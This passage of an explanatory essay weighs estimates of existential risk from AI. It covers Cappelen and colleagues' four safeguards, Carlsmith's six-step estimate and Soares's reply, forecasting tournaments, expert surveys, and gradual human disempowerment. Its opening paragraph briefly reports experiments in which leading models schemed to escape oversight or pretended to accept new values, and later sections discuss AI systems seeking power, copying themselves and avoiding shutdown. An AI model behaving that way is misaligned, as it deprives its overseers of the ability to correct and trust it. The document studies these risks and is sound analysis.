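In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that the strength of these arguments is still unclear. But they note that countries keep the peace partly by deterrence, which requires each side to be able to hurt the other, and that people might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also point to recent experiments in which leading models schemed to escape oversight or pretended to have accepted new values.

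Svarc and Thorstad give good reasons not to treat destruction as the default outcome. But their arguments don't show that AI systems will be safe, and a low estimate of the risk requires some positive reason to expect them to be safe.

### Small risks over a long time

Cappelen and colleagues object that oversight would have to be almost perfect. Shutdown switches, monitoring programs and human supervisors all sometimes fail, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the risk would be about 10% over a century and about 95% over 3,000 years.

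This assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If safety researchers halved it every 50 years, the total risk would stay below 10% however long people waited. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times, because each new ability may bring a dangerous period before researchers learn to control it. The danger during those periods therefore matters more than the average level of safety.

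### From four stories to one number

To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues start with the chance that scientific barriers fail. They multiply this by the chance that a ban fails if the barriers have failed, and so on through the list. They illustrate the method with imaginary people who hold different views.

| Chance that each safeguard works, if the earlier ones have failed | Resulting chance of destruction |
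|---|---|
| 90% for all four | 0.01% |
| 50% for all four | 6.25% |
| Barriers 10%, ban 20%, harmless goals 50%, oversight 40% | 21.6% |
| Barriers 5%, ban 30%, harmless goals 20%, oversight 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% for all four | 65.6% |

The most pessimistic of these people thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the most optimistic person does. They each calculate the risk by multiplying four of these probabilities, so their estimates differ by a factor of 6,561.

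Cappelen and colleagues think the risk of catastrophe is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks barriers or a ban have an 80% chance of stopping AI from becoming extremely powerful still accepts a 20% chance that they fail. To keep the total risk under 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that harmless goals or oversight would then prevent catastrophe.

Each 50% in this table is the probability that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed, so the 6.25% holds even if the safeguards are connected. People could go wrong by judging each safeguard separately, arriving at 50% each time, and multiplying. In the example with the shared cause, the right numbers to multiply are 50%, 64%, 76% and 84%.

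Grossi thinks that people who start from ignorance make this mistake. Some methods of oversight use trustworthy AI systems to watch others, so they are unavailable if nobody can make AI trustworthy. If such methods account for half of oversight's chance of working, losing them cuts that chance from 50% to 25% and raises the total risk to 9.4%. Counting a ban as another form of oversight raises the total to 10.4%. These figures depend on how one chooses to divide up the possibilities, but Grossi is right that 50% is too high for a safeguard that has lost half its methods.

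Grossi's other objection is that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, which could make the risk much lower. One extra way with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%, and four would reduce it to 0.4%. Since nobody knows how many there are, he doubts that the method can produce even a sensible range.

Dung, another critic, draws a more useful conclusion from the same problem. He argues that a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, because adding any missing ways would lower the estimate. Since a list of ways to be destroyed similarly gives a lower bound, he says researchers should use both. One way to survive that he finds missing is a world with many powerful AI systems, where each is prevented from taking over by the others.

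Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle to add this as a fifth way to survive. But they think their list already covers most of the plausible ways, so the true risk shouldn't be much below their estimate. Both bounds also depend on guesses. Someone who is too optimistic about oversight could still set the "upper bound" too low.

### Six steps or three

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk of disaster is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems gain power that people didn't intend them to have, and gave each step towards it a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

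| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look worth using | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
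| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value would be enough to double the original 5%. A probability of 40%, for example, would become 46%, and few people could say with confidence which of those two numbers is right.

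Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that even 5% is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he groups the argument into three steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

He and other critics worry that dividing an argument into many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. The combined probability of ten steps is 11% if each is 80% likely, and 60% if each is 95% likely. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the total. They may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage on purpose, that would suggest that people were bad at controlling them, which would make the next step more likely.

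The same arithmetic can also make survival look unlikely. Soares thinks it's more natural to list what has to go right, and if ten things each have an 80% chance of going right, there is only an 11% chance that they all will.

A single detailed story can mislead people in the opposite direction. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Likewise, a story in which an AI system escapes, copies itself and builds a weapon may seem more probable with each added detail, although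 adding details can't raise its probability.

If catastrophe could happen without a given step, that step describes only one route, and its probability shouldn't lower the estimate for other routes. Carlsmith's 5% leaves out terrorists, wars and governments that use obedient AI to seize power, and he says there are many other reasons to worry about AI. In Dung's terms, the 5% is a lower bound on the total risk.

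### What groups of forecasters think

Another approach is to ask many people. In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It compared experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The researchers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

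*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes how 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent April and May 2023 trying to find the source of their disagreement. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Who answered | Question about AI | Median answer |
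|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
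| AI researchers, 2023 | Causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |

The estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The experts in the tournament thought mass death was four times as likely as extinction. The question for AI researchers had no deadline and included human disempowerment, so their 5% isn't comparable with the experts' 3%.

The two groups in the collaboration barely moved towards each other, despite weeks of reading and arguing. But both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100, and their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome over that period and the worried group 40%, counting outcomes such as very low wellbeing or a large fall in population. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster could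 happen and how much evidence such a claim needs.

They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning whether this would happen would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. So the incidents of 2026 have probably not brought the groups into agreement, although those incidents are closer to that event than anything people had seen in 2023.

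A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts about their views and how well they knew the arguments. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn them.

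None of these groups has a track record in forecasting the end of humanity. Superforecasters have shown skill mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. People who study AI risk may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Informed people's forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100, and few put the risk at zero. All of these forecasts predate the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic.

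### Losing influence without an explosion

All these calculations work best for a disaster that people could recognise when it happened, but a slow loss of human influence might never look like a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that present trends and incentives could be enough to cause such a loss, even without a single transformative advance in AI.

One argument starts from the fact that companies, governments and culture have always needed people. Employers need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to keep people content. As AI systems take over the work, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Changes in one area also make it harder to resist changes in another. For example, a company that earns most of its money from AI can spend some of it on lobbying for laws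 that favour more AI.

Suppose companies replace workers with cheaper AI services, and wages fall from 60% of a country's income to 10% over thirty years. A general strike at the start would stop most of the economy, but at the end it might be little more than an inconvenience. Workers would have lost that power without anyone attacking them.

Almost none of the physical limits would prevent this. If chips stayed scarce and AI progress stayed steady, the process would only take longer. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related danger, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as weaker security and damaged political institutions, leave society so fragile that a single shock causes an irreversible collapse.

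The best reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow that process. Workers organise, voters change governments, and some countries take a different path. People also react to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it, and fear of losing influence to AI could cause a political revolt long before people had lost that influence.

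Opposition to data centres in the United States already shows signs of this. People can also keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners don't work, but they vote, own property and have considerable influence over governments.

Resistance has a mixed record, however. Replying to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation because of worker unrest. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but the ban has had little effect on technology overall. Unrest in one country also does little to slow AI in another. Pensioners have influence partly because younger people expect to grow old themselves, but AI systems would have no such reason to protect people who had stopped working.

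The strength of the reply probably depends on timing. People have the most power to resist while companies and governments still depend on them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička's argument makes a quiet slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because he expects that the struggle over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.
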